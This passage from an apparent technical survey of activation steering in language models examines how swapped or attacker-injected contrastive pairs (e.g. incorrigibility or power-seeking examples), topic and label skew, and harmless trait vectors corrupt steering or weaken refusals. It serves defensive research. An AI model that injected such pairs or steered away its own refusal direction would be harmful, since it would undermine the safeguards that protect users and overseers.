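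Even 8,068 points are only about 2% of the 410,000 in the Gaussian example, so the experiment does not show how well the classical algorithms would work with as much data as their guarantees require. There is less reason to expect more data to help the Lee-Valiant estimator, because collecting more inliers and outliers doesn't separate them if they lie at similar distances from the centre. Anderson and Phillips found something similar with the cat and dog images. Only quantum entropy scoring and median of means clearly improved on the ordinary mean, even when there were far more images than dimensions.

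## Checking, filtering and weighting the examples

A robust estimator discards activations that lie far from the rest, so it can do little to separate good examples from bad ones when both lie equally far out. A developer can instead check whether each pair's difference points the same way as the others, measure the size of that difference, or compare the pair with a few trusted examples. Researchers developed and tested most of these methods on ordinary datasets to get better vectors, but we can use algebra to predict how the methods would handle swapped or injected pairs.

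### Agreement between the pairs

The simplest check compares each pair with the steering vector it helped produce. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measures the cosine similarity between the pair's activation difference and the vector, and calls this similarity directional agreement.

Braun computed vectors for 36 behaviours in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, using 250 pairs for each, and tested them on 500 other questions. In the six datasets that steered best, the pair differences agreed closely with the vector. In the six that steered worst, the differences were scattered, and some were perpendicular to the vector. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found the same link between agreement and reliable steering. Braun compared ordinary datasets with each other and did not test the effect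 of adding errors to one of them.

Swapping a pair reverses its difference, so its cosine similarity to the vector changes sign. Let g be the average agreement of the clean pairs. If a fraction ε of the pairs is swapped at random and the vector keeps its direction, the average becomes:

```
(1 − ε) × g  +  ε × (−g)  =  (1 − 2ε) × g
```

If g is 0.5 and 30% of the pairs are swapped, average agreement falls to 0.2. A developer can't tell from this average alone whether the labels are bad or the behaviour is hard to steer. The agreement values for individual pairs are more informative, because swapped labels produce one group near 0.5 and another near −0.5, while a clean but difficult dataset might have a single group around 0.2.

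The developer can also estimate the swap rate, ε, by averaging the absolute values. In this example that average is still 0.5. Dividing the signed average, 0.2, by 0.5 gives 0.4, which equals 1 − 2ε, so ε is 0.3. The estimate is too high if many correct pairs have negative agreement, as may happen in datasets that steer poorly.

In small datasets, each pair's agreement with the vector is noticeably inflated because the pair contributes to that vector. Even if 40 pairs had nothing in common, their average agreement would be about 0.16. Leaving each pair out of the mean before scoring it avoids this.

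Agreement can also reveal pairs from another behaviour, depending on the behaviour. The table gives average agreement as a multiple of g, based on the idealised calculation with a corruption rate of 30%, vectors of equal length and equally consistent pairs for both behaviours.

| Intended behaviour | Injected behaviour | Cosine between the two | Agreement of correct pairs | Agreement of injected pairs |
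| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coordination | Incorrigibility | −0.67 | 0.91 | −0.31 |
| Myopic reward | Power-seeking | −0.12 | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| Coordination | Power-seeking | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

A developer who reads every pair with negative agreement in a coordination dataset would find the incorrigibility pairs, but power-seeking pairs in the same dataset look almost like correct ones.

### Separation of the two sides

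Braun's second diagnostic is the discriminability index, which Hundia and colleagues used to rank layers. It is the gap between the two sides along the steering vector, divided by their spread. Braun found that behaviours whose two sides were better separated were easier to steer reliably.

Swapped labels reduce this index in two ways. They shrink the gap D to (1 − 2ε)D, and they widen both groups because each now contains points from the other side. If σ is the original spread, the index becomes:

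```
(1 − 2ε) D  /  √(σ² + ε(1 − ε) D²)
```

| Pairs swapped | Index, well-separated behaviour | Index, poorly separated behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 2.0 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.3 | 0.56 |
| 30% | 0.77 | 0.36 |

When the clean data separate a behaviour well, swapping one pair in ten halves the index and lowers average agreement by only a fifth, so the index is the more sensitive warning. But an index of 1.3 could come from an excellent dataset with 20% of its pairs swapped or from a mediocre clean one, so the developer needs something to compare it with.

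A small set of hand-checked pairs can provide that comparison. Braun found that for most datasets, a vector computed from 100 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.9 to one computed from 500. The 100 pairs were drawn from the same 500, so the similarity is somewhat higher than it would be with separate data. Still, the result suggests that checking 100 to 150 pairs by hand is often enough for a usable reference vector. The developer can then score the remaining pairs against this vector instead of a mean that may be corrupt.

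### Keeping the largest differences

In *SAFESTEER*, Ghosh, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) steer models away from harmful content without making them refuse, using a separate vector for each category of harm. They compute the difference between the harmful and harmless activations in each pair and keep only the differences longer than the median. They reason that harmful and harmless texts often share a topic, so a small difference may mean that the model has not separated the harm from the topic.

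The main results do not isolate the effect of pruning. At the best settings, steering Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) with vectors from all the activations, without pruning, reduced unsafe responses to zero in three harm categories, from initial rates of 80% to 92.5%. Coherence scores fell by a third or more. One piece of evidence for pruning is a two-dimensional plot for one category, terrorism and organised crime. Harmful and harmless activations overlapped before pruning and were somewhat separated afterwards. The data contained ordinary noise, partly because the harmless texts were often general and did not match the harmful texts.

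Pruning by length cannot detect swapped pairs, because swapping a pair changes its difference from d to −d, which has the same length. For example, (3, 4) and (−3, −4) both have length 5, so the filter keeps both or drops both. If 30% of 800 pairs are swapped at random and the filter keeps 400, about 30% of those 400 will be swapped too.

The method is better suited to removing pairs whose two responses barely differ, since those have small differences. It could make other faults worse. Two unrelated strings of random characters, for example, may produce a larger difference than two copies of a question that end in different letters. If 30% of the pairs in a dataset were random text and all of them had differences larger than the median, they would make up 60% of the pairs that remained. Injected pairs would also become a larger share of the data if an attacker had chosen examples with large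 differences. The Lee-Valiant estimator tends to do the opposite, because it gives less weight to points far from the centre.

### Denoising with a sparse autoencoder

Filtering can also keep every example but remove parts of each activation. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few directions from a very large list. Many of these directions correspond to recognisable concepts, and the amount of each in an activation is called a latent.

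Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, use the latents in four steps:

1. Encode every positive and negative activation. For Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), this gives 131,072 latents per activation.
2. For each latent, find the gap between its average on the positive side and its average on the negative side.
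3. Keep the k latents with the largest gaps, ignoring sign, and set the others to zero.
4. Rebuild the activations from what remains and compute the steering vector as usual.

They tested the vectors on 50 open-ended questions per behaviour, and another model judged the answers. The table shows how many percentage points steering with a difference of means added to the share of answers that matched the behaviour.

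| Behaviour | Without denoising | k = 1,000 | Best of four values of k |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI coordination | 38 | 46 | 46 |
| Refusal | 34 | 32 | 32 |
| Sycophancy | 16 | 22 | 26 |
| Survival instinct | 14 | 18 | 22 |
| Myopic reward | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Corrigibility | 14 | 18 | 18 |

Denoising helped modestly on average. Choosing the best k for each behaviour raised the average from about 20 points to 26, but this overstates the benefit because k was chosen on the same questions used for testing. With one k for all six behaviours, the average change ranged from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 3.7, depending on k. Each question is worth two points, so the eight-point improvement for coordination is a difference of four answers.

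Zhao and colleagues also added the discarded latents back at increasing strength, and steering generally got worse, which supports their view that those latents are mostly noise. The test amplified parts of the activations, while the examples and their labels stayed correct.

Random swaps should affect the method much as they affect the ordinary mean. Swapping a fraction ε of the pairs multiplies every latent's gap by 1 − 2ε, so the ranking stays the same apart from chance variation. The last step adds up directions in proportion to those gaps, so the denoised vector shrinks by the same factor as an ordinary one. Denoising could still help by removing noise that a larger steering strength α would otherwise amplify.

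Injected pairs are a different problem because they create real gaps. At a corruption rate of 30%, a latent that responds only to the injected behaviour has 0.3 times the gap it would have in a dataset devoted to that behaviour. Noise latents have gaps near zero, so a selection of 1,000 latents would probably include this one. One possible safeguard is to look up what the top-ranked latents represent. For example, a latent associated with evading oversight would be suspicious if the dataset was meant to cover myopic reward.

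### Weighting examples by their influence

Influence weighting uses separate reference examples to define the behaviour, whereas the methods described so far rely on the possibly corrupted dataset itself. In *Steering by Influence*, Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026) give each reference prompt two endings, only one of which expresses the concept. For the concept "giraffe", one prompt describes somebody looking out of the window and seeing "an elegant tall", and the two endings are "striding giraffe" and "soaring cloud".

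For each prompt, they compute how changes to the model's parameters would make the first ending more likely relative to the second. Averaging over prompts gives a direction q in the space of parameters. The influence score of a steering example z then estimates how much extra training on z would strengthen the concept:

```
score(z) = − qᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z)
```

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the model's prediction error on z, and the minus sign gives the direction in which training on z would move the parameters. The matrix G measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to each change in the parameters. Its inverse lowers the scores of examples that would change the model's predictions broadly. The term λI keeps the inverse stable.

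Dixon and colleagues standardise the scores within each layer and convert them into weights proportional to exp(score/τ). A large τ makes the weights nearly equal, while a small one concentrates them on a few examples.

The weights are applied to two existing methods, AcT and LinEAS. Both rescale and shift each coordinate of an activation so that activations from ordinary text resemble those from text with the concept. AcT fits each layer separately, while LinEAS trains all the layers together. The table gives results for Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion), as judged by another model. MMLU is a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing scores about 0.25.

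| Aim | Model | Method | Unweighted | Weighted | MMLU, unweighted | MMLU, weighted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer toxic responses | Gemma | AcT | 8.3% | 3.1% | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Fewer toxic responses | Gemma | LinEAS | 9.5% | 1.8% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Fewer toxic responses | Llama | AcT | 25.7% | 17.7% | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Fewer toxic responses | Llama | LinEAS | 10.1% | 5.2% | 0.55 | 0.55 |
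| Mentioning an object | Gemma | AcT | 70.8% | 72.1% | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Mentioning an object | Gemma | LinEAS | 54.4% | 58.4% | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Mentioning an object | Llama | AcT | 25.1% | 2.9% | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Mentioning an object | Llama | LinEAS | 28.7% | 42.0% | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The strongest evidence for weighting comes from LinEAS, where toxic responses fell by half or more and knowledge scores did not change. With AcT, weighting often damaged the model. Llama mentioned the target object less often than without steering and became much worse at predicting ordinary text. When the behaviour score rises but the MMLU score falls, weighting may have done little more than strengthen the steering. Dixon and colleagues suggest comparing methods at equal levels of capability.

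TruthfulQA tests whether models prefer true answers to common falsehoods. On Gemma, with 1,024 training pairs, weighting raised AcT's score for the probability given to true answers from 0.40 to 0.48. It made almost no difference to LinEAS.

These benchmarks used ordinary datasets, so it is uncertain how much the weights would protect against corruption. Suppose 30% of the examples are bad, their scores are one standard deviation below those of the good ones, and τ is 1. Each bad example then gets about 37% of the weight of a good one, and the bad examples' combined share of the weight falls from 30% to 14%. This protection depends on the reference examples being correct. Dixon and colleagues generated theirs with a language model and inspected all 507 by hand.

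Swapped multiple-choice pairs would be harder to detect. The gradient covers the whole text, and the two sides of such a pair differ only in the answer letter, so both sides would probably get similar scores. A developer could instead subtract one side's score from the other's, which would cancel most of the question's contribution. A negative difference would suggest that the pair is swapped.

Influence scores also take more compute than the other checks, because they need a gradient for every example and an estimate of G. Projecting each activation onto a direction computed from the same reference examples takes less compute. Dixon and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.32 between these projections and the influence scores, so the two methods rank the examples differently. The low correlation doesn't show which method gives better steering.

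### A gate trained on noisy activations

*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* leaves the steering examples as they are and varies the strength of steering for each token. A classifier at each layer, called a gate, estimates the probability p that a token's activation resembles undesired text. The model then receives only that share of the push:

```
h  ←  h + p · α · v
```

The gate learns from 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences. On Qwen 2.5 (1.5 billion parameters), ordinary steering reduced toxicity from 25.5% to 13.7%, and gated steering reduced it to 8.6% with the same limits on lost quality.

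In the noise test described earlier, the researchers degraded the training data by adding Gaussian noise at levels of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 to the activations from which the gate learned. Steering fell to about half strength because the gate could not tell the two equally sized training groups apart. A classifier in that position gives each group a probability close to its share of the training data, so 10 toxic and 90 harmless sentences would have led to steering at about a tenth of full strength.

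This noise hides the difference between the groups without reversing it, so the test does not measure the effect of swapped labels. Suppose a text has probability p of being toxic. If a fraction ε of the labels is swapped at random, a classifier that fits them accurately gives ε + (1 − 2ε)p instead of p. At a swap rate of 30%, text that is certainly toxic gets 0.7 of the push, and text that is certainly harmless gets 0.3. If the same errors also shortened the steering vector to 0.4 of its length, toxic text would get only 0.28 of the intended push.

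When more than 50% of the labels are wrong, the gate reverses and steers harmless text more strongly than toxic text. The fallback to half strength therefore applies only when the data is uninformative, and mostly wrong labels could make the gate worse than having no gate.

### A direction that ignores swapped labels

Principal component analysis offers a way to find the steering direction without using the labels. The argument here is mathematical reasoning, not an experimental result. Let dᵢ be the activation difference of pair i, and form the matrix:

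```
M = (1/N) Σ dᵢ dᵢᵀ
```

The first principal component is the unit vector u that maximizes the average of (u · dᵢ)², which is also the leading eigenvector of M. Swapping pair i replaces dᵢ with −dᵢ, but (−dᵢ)(−dᵢ)ᵀ = dᵢdᵢᵀ, so M and its principal component stay the same no matter which pairs are swapped or how many.

This works only if the differences are uncentred, meaning their mean is not subtracted first. Subtracting the mean would remove the shared direction the method is meant to find, and the mean depends on the labels.

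The two differences in the first worked example, (2, 5) and (6, 1), have a mean of (4, 3). Their first principal component is (0.84, 0.55), less than 4 degrees from the direction of the mean. Swapping the second pair changes the mean to (−2, 2), nearly perpendicular to the correct vector, but does not change the principal component.

The data don't determine the component's sign, because u and −u fit equally well. If fewer than half of the pairs are swapped, the corrupted mean still gives the correct sign, but a developer who doesn't know the swap rate needs some trusted pairs. If each trusted pair has an 80% chance of pointing the right way, a majority vote among 11 is right about 99% of the time. The component also has length 1 whatever the data, so the developer has to choose α separately.

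Squaring the differences has a drawback even when the labels are correct. In balanced multiple-choice data, the effects of the answer letters cancel in the mean but add up in M, so the first component may represent "A" versus "B" unless the developer removes that direction first.

Behaviours that differ between subjects cause a similar problem. In the earlier example of pairs about money, (4, 0), and pairs about time, (0, 3), the principal component of the clean data is (1, 0), which represents only the pairs about money. It lies 37 degrees from the clean mean. The swaps among the pairs about time turned the mean by a smaller angle.

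Pairs from another behaviour can still change the direction of the component. The table compares the component with the difference of means at a corruption rate of 30%, again in the idealised calculation without variation between pairs.

| Intended behaviour | Injected behaviour | Length of injected vector | Turn of the mean | Turn of the component |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coordination | Incorrigibility | Equal | 24° | 12° |
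| Myopic reward | Power-seeking | Equal | 24° | 5° |
| Coordination | Power-seeking | Equal | 11° | 10° |
| Myopic reward | Power-seeking | Double | 43° | 74° |

When the difference vectors have equal length, the component turns less than the mean does, because it follows the strongest direction instead of blending the two. In the coordination and incorrigibility case, it even turns away from incorrigibility, because the method cannot distinguish an incorrigibility pair from a swapped corrigibility pair. When the injected differences are twice as long, power-seeking, the injected behaviour, becomes the strongest direction, and the component mostly represents it. Scaling every difference to the same length before forming M would remove the advantage an attacker gains from longer differences, but injected pairs could still dominate if they agree with each other more closely than the correct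 pairs do.

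## Datasets skewed by topic, answer label or wording

A steering dataset can produce a poor vector even if every example is correct. This happens when the positive and negative examples differ systematically in something besides the behaviour, such as topic, answer letter or use of negation. A vector computed as the difference of means encodes these differences along with the behaviour.

*Steering Without Breaking* (2026) reports a case of this in LLaDA, a language model that refines a whole passage in steps rather than writing from left to right. Steering it toward formality made it repeat "president of the Senate" instead of writing formal reviews, because the steering features activated the vocabulary of one subject area.

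### Why the usual safeguards miss a skew

Suppose that an incidental feature appears in a share p of the positive examples and a share q of the negative ones, and that it shifts an activation by t. If b is the difference due to the behaviour itself, the steering vector is:

```
v = b + (p − q) t
```

The feature cancels out if it is equally common on both sides of the pairs, even if it is very common. Otherwise, part of it stays in the vector, no matter how many pairs there are.

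A set of multiple-choice pairs might have b = (3, 0), with the activation for the letter A differing from the one for B by t = (0, 5). If the positive answer is (A) in half the pairs, the vector is (3, 0). If it is (A) in 90% of them, p is 0.9, q is 0.1, and the vector is (3, 4). Its larger component then represents a preference for the letter A, even though every label is correct.

All of these pairs are inliers by Anderson and colleagues' definition, so a robust mean estimator has no corrupted minority to find. The only minority is the 10% of pairs that partly offset the skew. If the estimator discarded only those pairs, p would rise to 1, q would fall to 0, and the vector would become (3, 5), which is even further from the behaviour.

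Agreement between pairs, which Braun linked to reliable steering, is also misleading here because it makes the worse dataset look better. Every pair in the balanced dataset has a cosine similarity of 0.51 to the vector, while the average in the skewed dataset is 0.86. In the skewed dataset, pairs whose positive answer is (B) have negative agreement, and a developer who deleted them as suspected swaps would leave the dataset completely skewed.

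Checking a sample by hand only confirms that the labels are correct, unless the reviewer also compares the dataset's two sides for topic, answer letter and wording. Influence weighting would also pass on the skew if its reference examples shared it.

### An experiment with topic skew

*Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) describes a version of contrastive pairs for questions with one best answer and several incorrect ones. For each question, the method subtracts the average activation of the incorrect answers from that of the best answer, then averages the differences over the questions. Because both sides answer the same question, this removes most differences in topic, as ordinary contrastive pairs do.

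Many datasets lack such matches, including Ghosh and colleagues', whose harmful and harmless texts were often unmatched. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, measured how topic skew affects steering when the data is unmatched.

They took ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark that tests whether steering can add a concept such as fishing or dog training to answers to unrelated requests. They sorted the example texts into five topic groups by their activations and built two datasets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, and the other took about 90% of its examples from a single group. A language model rated the steered answers from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept, relevance to the request, and fluency. The AxBench score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

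The main comparison used a vector centred on the grand mean, which is the average of each concept's mean activation. The vector is the target concept's mean activation minus the grand mean. The table compares this vector with two corrected versions.

| Vector | Score, natural topic mix | Score, skewed topics | Cosine with topic direction, skewed topics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Centred on the grand mean | 0.565 | 0.306 | 0.849 |
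| Same, with the known topic direction removed | not given | 0.583 | 0 by construction |
| Contrastive projection | about 0.62 | 0.543 | 0.071 |

The skew lowered the uncorrected vector's score by 46%. The vector has a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, so the part outside that direction has only 53% of the total length. Xenos and colleagues scale every vector to length 1 before applying it, so at a given strength at most about half of the usual push goes toward the concept.

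To remove the topic direction, the researchers used topic labels to find the direction u, then subtracted the component of the vector v along it, u(u · v). The recovery to 0.583 is good evidence that the topic caused the loss. But a developer can only remove a confound this way after identifying it and labelling the examples for it.

### How contrastive projection works

The method that Xenos and colleagues propose needs no topic labels. It uses examples of other concepts to find directions in which texts vary whatever the concept, and removes those directions from the vector:

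1. Compute the target concept's displacement δ, its mean activation minus the grand mean.
2. For each concept, compute a scatter matrix S, which records how far its examples lie from the grand mean in every direction.
3. Subtract the average scatter of the other concepts, multiplied by a weight r, from the target's scatter.
4. Find the k leading eigenvectors of the result. These are the directions in which the target's scatter exceeds the weighted scatter of the others by the most.
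5. Project δ onto those k directions and use the result as the steering vector.

In symbols, with the eigenvectors as the columns of W:

```
A = S_target − r · (average S of the other concepts)
v = W Wᵀ δ
```

As a two-dimensional example, let the first coordinate represent the concept and the second the topic. A skewed dataset gives δ = (3, 5), which has a cosine of 0.86 with the topic direction. Suppose the target's examples vary around their own mean with a variance of 1 in each coordinate. The other concepts cover many topics, so their average scatter is 1 along the concept and 20 along the topic. Then:

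```
S_target = [10  15]        average S of the others = [1   0]
           [15  26]                                  [0  20]
```

With k = 1, the vector points along the leading eigenvector, whose direction depends on r.

| Weight r | Direction of the vector | Cosine with topic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (0.51, 0.86) | 0.86 |
| 1 | (0.74, 0.67) | 0.67 |
| 10 | (1.00, 0.09) | 0.09 |

At r = 0, the method uses only the target's own scatter, and the skew remains. A large r removes nearly all of the skew because the other concepts vary so much by topic. The right setting differs between concepts. Xenos and colleagues chose k and r for each concept by cross-validation, and the selected values of r on AxBench ranged from 0 to 300.

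The projection can remove a confound only if the other concepts also vary along it. If the target's examples all end with the same disclaimer and no other texts contain one, there is no such variation to subtract, so the disclaimer stays in the vector. The projection can also remove too much if the comparison set includes behaviours close to the target. For example, including wealth-seeking might remove part of a power-seeking vector that the developer wanted to keep.

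For the same reason, the method might partly protect against examples of another behaviour mixed into the dataset. If incorrigibility were one of the comparison concepts, the method would penalise its direction. A coordination vector computed from corrupted data would then lose some of the part that came from the mixed-in examples, but also some of its legitimate push against incorrigibility. Xenos and colleagues did not test this.

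On ordinary data, the projection beat six other steering methods in all 12 combinations of three models and four benchmarks. On AxBench, it scored 0.36 to 0.47 points higher than the difference of means. Some of this advantage comes from tuning k and r, which the difference of means doesn't have. With k fixed at 32 and r at 1, the AxBench scores were 0.14 to 0.19 points lower, but the method still led in 10 of the 12 combinations. In a test that varied the number of comparison concepts, 5 to 10 gave most of the benefit.

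Xenos and colleagues also show a quick way to look for an unwanted topic: pass the vector through the model's output layer and list the highest-scoring words. For a vector meant to represent date-related programming, the difference of means gave "negotiations", "conditions" and "interests", while the projected vector gave code for handling dates and times.

### When the vector learns an answer label

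In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) asked a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to judge whether a second statement follows from a first (entailment) or contradicts it. The model answered "entailment" almost every time. It correctly accepted that if Alice is a friend of Bob, Bob is a friend of Alice, but it also accepted that if Alice is married to Bob, Alice is married to herself. It missed all 4,957 contradictions in one test set.

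To correct this, they computed a steering vector as the mean activation of successes minus the mean activation of failures. According to their appendix, the vector came from 100 successes and 100 failures, all on contradiction questions, with worked examples in the prompt to obtain the successes. The two groups are therefore well matched in content. But every success ends in the label "contradiction" and every failure in "entailment", so the vector could represent better reasoning or simply a preference for one word. (A passage in the main text describes the successes as mostly entailment questions. The labels would separate the groups in that case too.)

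The vector raised accuracy to 100% when applied only to contradiction questions. When Yuan and Vlachos then applied it to 500 entailment questions, accuracy fell from the unsteered model's 99.6% to 40.4%, and false "contradiction" answers rose from 2 to 298. This suggests that the vector made the model more likely to answer "contradiction" and did not improve its reasoning.

Two further tests support this reading. On three other reasoning benchmarks, adding a constant directly to the target label's logit, without a steering vector, gave the same accuracy as steering. Steering only at the final label corrected every contradiction, while steering only during the reasoning before it corrected none.

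The paper is inconsistent about weaker steering, however. According to its text, no strength corrected the answers on contradictions without harming those on entailments, but its table shows perfect accuracy at strengths from 0.25 to 1 and a collapse at 1.5, the strength used in the main test. If the table's figures include entailment questions, part of the damage came from steering too strongly.

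A label direction can persist even when the data is shuffled. As a control, Yuan and Vlachos randomly assigned the examples to "success" and "failure", and the resulting vector still flipped the model's answers. Shuffling should cancel most of the label difference between the two groups, but they scale each vector to length 1, which would amplify any difference left by chance and may explain the result.

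### Three untested remedies

Yuan and Vlachos name three ways to keep the label out of the vector:

- Balance the labels within the successes and within the failures, so that their effect cancels in the subtraction.
- Remove the part of the vector that lies along the model's output directions for the labels.
- Add examples with the labels exchanged, so that the vector has to reflect the logical structure instead of the word.

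They don't report testing any of these. The only alternative they tried was extracting the vector with principal component analysis, which failed in much the same way, with entailment accuracy falling to 44.2%.

Balancing is the simplest remedy, but it requires successes and failures under both labels, so it is hardest to apply where the confound is strongest. In the test set with 4,957 contradictions, the model answered about 99.7% of the 11,427 entailment questions correctly, which leaves only about 30 failures. Without extra help, it answered none of the contradictions correctly.

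Developers can subtract the label directions from any vector, much as they would a known topic direction. They can apply the same kind of subtraction to a refusal direction. If the vector mostly encodes a preference for the label, little of use may remain. The removal may also be incomplete, because the steering takes place at layer 13 of 16 and the last layers could turn some other direction into a preference for the label.

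Ordinary multiple-choice datasets are easier to balance, but balancing does not remove every effect of the answer label. Tan and colleagues randomised whether A or B, and where relevant Yes or No, marked the positive answer, yet the effect of steering still depended on the label. In one corrigibility dataset, the model was easier to steer when the positive answer was B, while in a self-awareness dataset it was easier to steer when the positive answer was A. Balancing keeps the average letter effect out of the vector, but the model can still respond to the vector differently for each letter.

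A developer can detect both problems by scoring the test questions separately for each label. A vector that mostly prefers A will raise the score on questions where A is the positive answer and lower it on those where B is. If the test questions have the same skew as the training pairs, the overall average will hide this difference.

### Wording that gives away the answer

Even when questions are matched and answer letters are balanced, the wording of the answers can still skew a dataset. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the corruption study, examined this in TruthfulQA, where each question has a correct answer and an incorrect one that repeats a common misconception. The paper tested whether a simple classifier could tell correct answers from incorrect ones without seeing the question.

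The classifier uses six surface features: the number of negations, whether the answer opens with a negation, the rate of hedging words, the number of words, their average length, and the variety of vocabulary. It reached 68.9% accuracy and an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.715. The AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

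Negation mattered most. Without the two negation features, the AUC fell to 0.592. This is partly expected, since the right response to a misconception is often a denial. But a "truthfulness" vector computed from these pairs could also push the model toward denial, which would be wrong when the true answer is yes.

Some other datasets are more skewed. On HaluEval QA, which pairs accurate answers with invented ones, the AUC was 0.973. The invented answers average 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3, so a steering vector meant to make answers more accurate could mostly make them shorter.

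### How Audit-Prune removes the cues

Namjoo and colleagues' method, Audit-Prune, deletes the pairs that do most to make the classifier work. For each pair it computes the gap between the correct and incorrect answer on every feature, in standard deviations. A feature counts only if the pair's gap points the same way as the average gap in the dataset, and the classifier's weight for the feature determines how much it counts:

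```
score = Σ |weight| × |gap|    (over features that match the dataset's skew)
```

Suppose correct answers in the dataset tend to have more negations and more words, and these features have weights of 0.8 and 0.2. In one pair, the correct answer is 2 standard deviations higher on negation but 1 lower on length. The pair scores 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, because the length difference runs against the trend and adds nothing.

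The algorithm removes the pair with the highest score, refits the classifier, and repeats this until the AUC is at most 0.53. It then restores any deleted pair that does not push the AUC above that limit. On TruthfulQA it kept 476 of 790 pairs, with an AUC of 0.528. Without refitting, deleting pairs in order of their initial scores never brought the AUC below 0.58.

To see whether the cues mislead models, Namjoo and colleagues trained classifiers on the internal representations of nine language models. They tested the classifiers on 131 new pairs with the cues reversed, so that the false answers contained the negation and hedging. The classifier for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters picked the true answer in 26.7% of pairs when trained on all of TruthfulQA, and in 45.0% when trained on the cleaned pairs. Training on a random subset of the same size gave 24.2%, so the improvement did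 not come from having fewer examples. Cleaning significantly improved accuracy on the reversed pairs for five of the nine classifiers, but made no significant difference to any of them on naturally worded questions.

Namjoo and colleagues' classifiers are linear, so each one relies on a single direction in activation space, and the results show that wording can distort that direction. Wording could plausibly distort steering vectors in a similar way, but the study did not measure the effect on steering, and how much it would change a steered model's behaviour is unknown. Even the cleaned Llama classifier stayed below the 50% expected from guessing, so the six features probably do not capture every cue.

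A developer could still run the same audit on a steering dataset without losing much precision. Keeping 476 of 790 pairs raises the sampling error by about 29%, if the remaining pairs vary as much as before. The audit has to leave out any feature that is part of the behaviour. In the conciseness dataset described in *Public LLM Datasets on Hugging Face*, the two answers are meant to differ in length, so an audit that included word count would delete the pairs that best show the behaviour.

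## Steering data that weakens a model's refusals

A steering vector can make a model answer requests that it would normally refuse, even if every example in the vector's dataset is harmless. Researchers have found this side effect in vectors for output format and for ordinary character traits. Testing the intended behaviour does not reveal it, so a developer has to test refusals separately or measure how much the vector overlaps with the direction in activation space that represents refusing.

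### The refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a single direction that controls refusal in each of 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They took the mean activation over 128 harmful instructions and subtracted the mean over 128 harmless ones. This gave one candidate vector for each layer and token position between the end of the request and the start of the answer. They then tested adding and removing each candidate on another 32 instructions of each kind, and kept the one that controlled refusal best while changing little else.

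Adding this vector made the models refuse harmless requests. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model declined, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the vector's direction from the activations made models much less likely to refuse harmful requests. These two results are better evidence that the vector affects refusal than the difference of means alone, which may also reflect differences in subject matter between harmful and harmless instructions.

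### Why a harmless trait can overlap with refusal

Let r be the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. Adding a steering vector v at strength α changes the activation's component along r by:

```
change along refusal = α (v · r) = α |v| cos(v, r)
```

If the refusal direction r is (0, 1) and the steering vector v is (4, −3), steering at strength α = 1 lowers the refusal component of the model's activations by 3, and steering at α = 2 lowers it by 6. The developer may have wanted only the change from the first component of v, the 4.

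A steering vector can overlap with a model's refusal direction because the two sides of its dataset may incidentally differ in willingness to comply, just as they may differ in topic or answer letter. In a sycophancy pair, for example, the positive answer goes along with the user, which is roughly the opposite of refusing. Overlap by chance alone would matter little, since random directions in a model's high-dimensional activation space are almost perpendicular.

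Randomly swapped labels shrink the whole steering vector, including the part that weakens refusals. Raising the steering strength α to restore the intended trait therefore also restores the vector's effect on refusals.

### Two harmless datasets

In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) computed vectors from two datasets that a developer might plausibly use. The compliance dataset, meant to stop needless refusals, combines 100 everyday instructions with the opening of a helpful answer and the opening of a refusal. The JSON dataset contains 400 questions, each with and without an instruction to answer in JSON, a structured text format that programs can read.

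Both vectors worked as intended. In Gemma, for example, the compliance vector cut refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1%, and the JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON from 69% to 81%. The table shows how often the models refused harmful requests when no one tried to trick them into complying.

| Model | No steering | Compliance vector | JSON vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 85% | 79% | 75% |
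| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 25% | 11% | 23% |
| Gemma (7 billion) | 85% | 53% | 70% |

Refusal rates fell in all six cases, though the two-point drop for Llama 3 with the JSON vector could be chance. The measured rates depend heavily on the classifier used to identify refusals. With a second classifier, Llama 3's refusal rate was 86% without steering and 30% with the compliance vector. The rate fell under both classifiers, but their results for the unsteered model differ by 61 percentage points.

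A response that is not a refusal may still be harmless, so Xiong and colleagues also counted harmful answers to 400 direct requests. The compliance vector raised Llama 3's rate of harmful answers from 2% to 38.5%, and the JSON vector raised Llama 2's from 0% to 11.5%. The JSON result is more surprising because nothing in that dataset concerns refusing.

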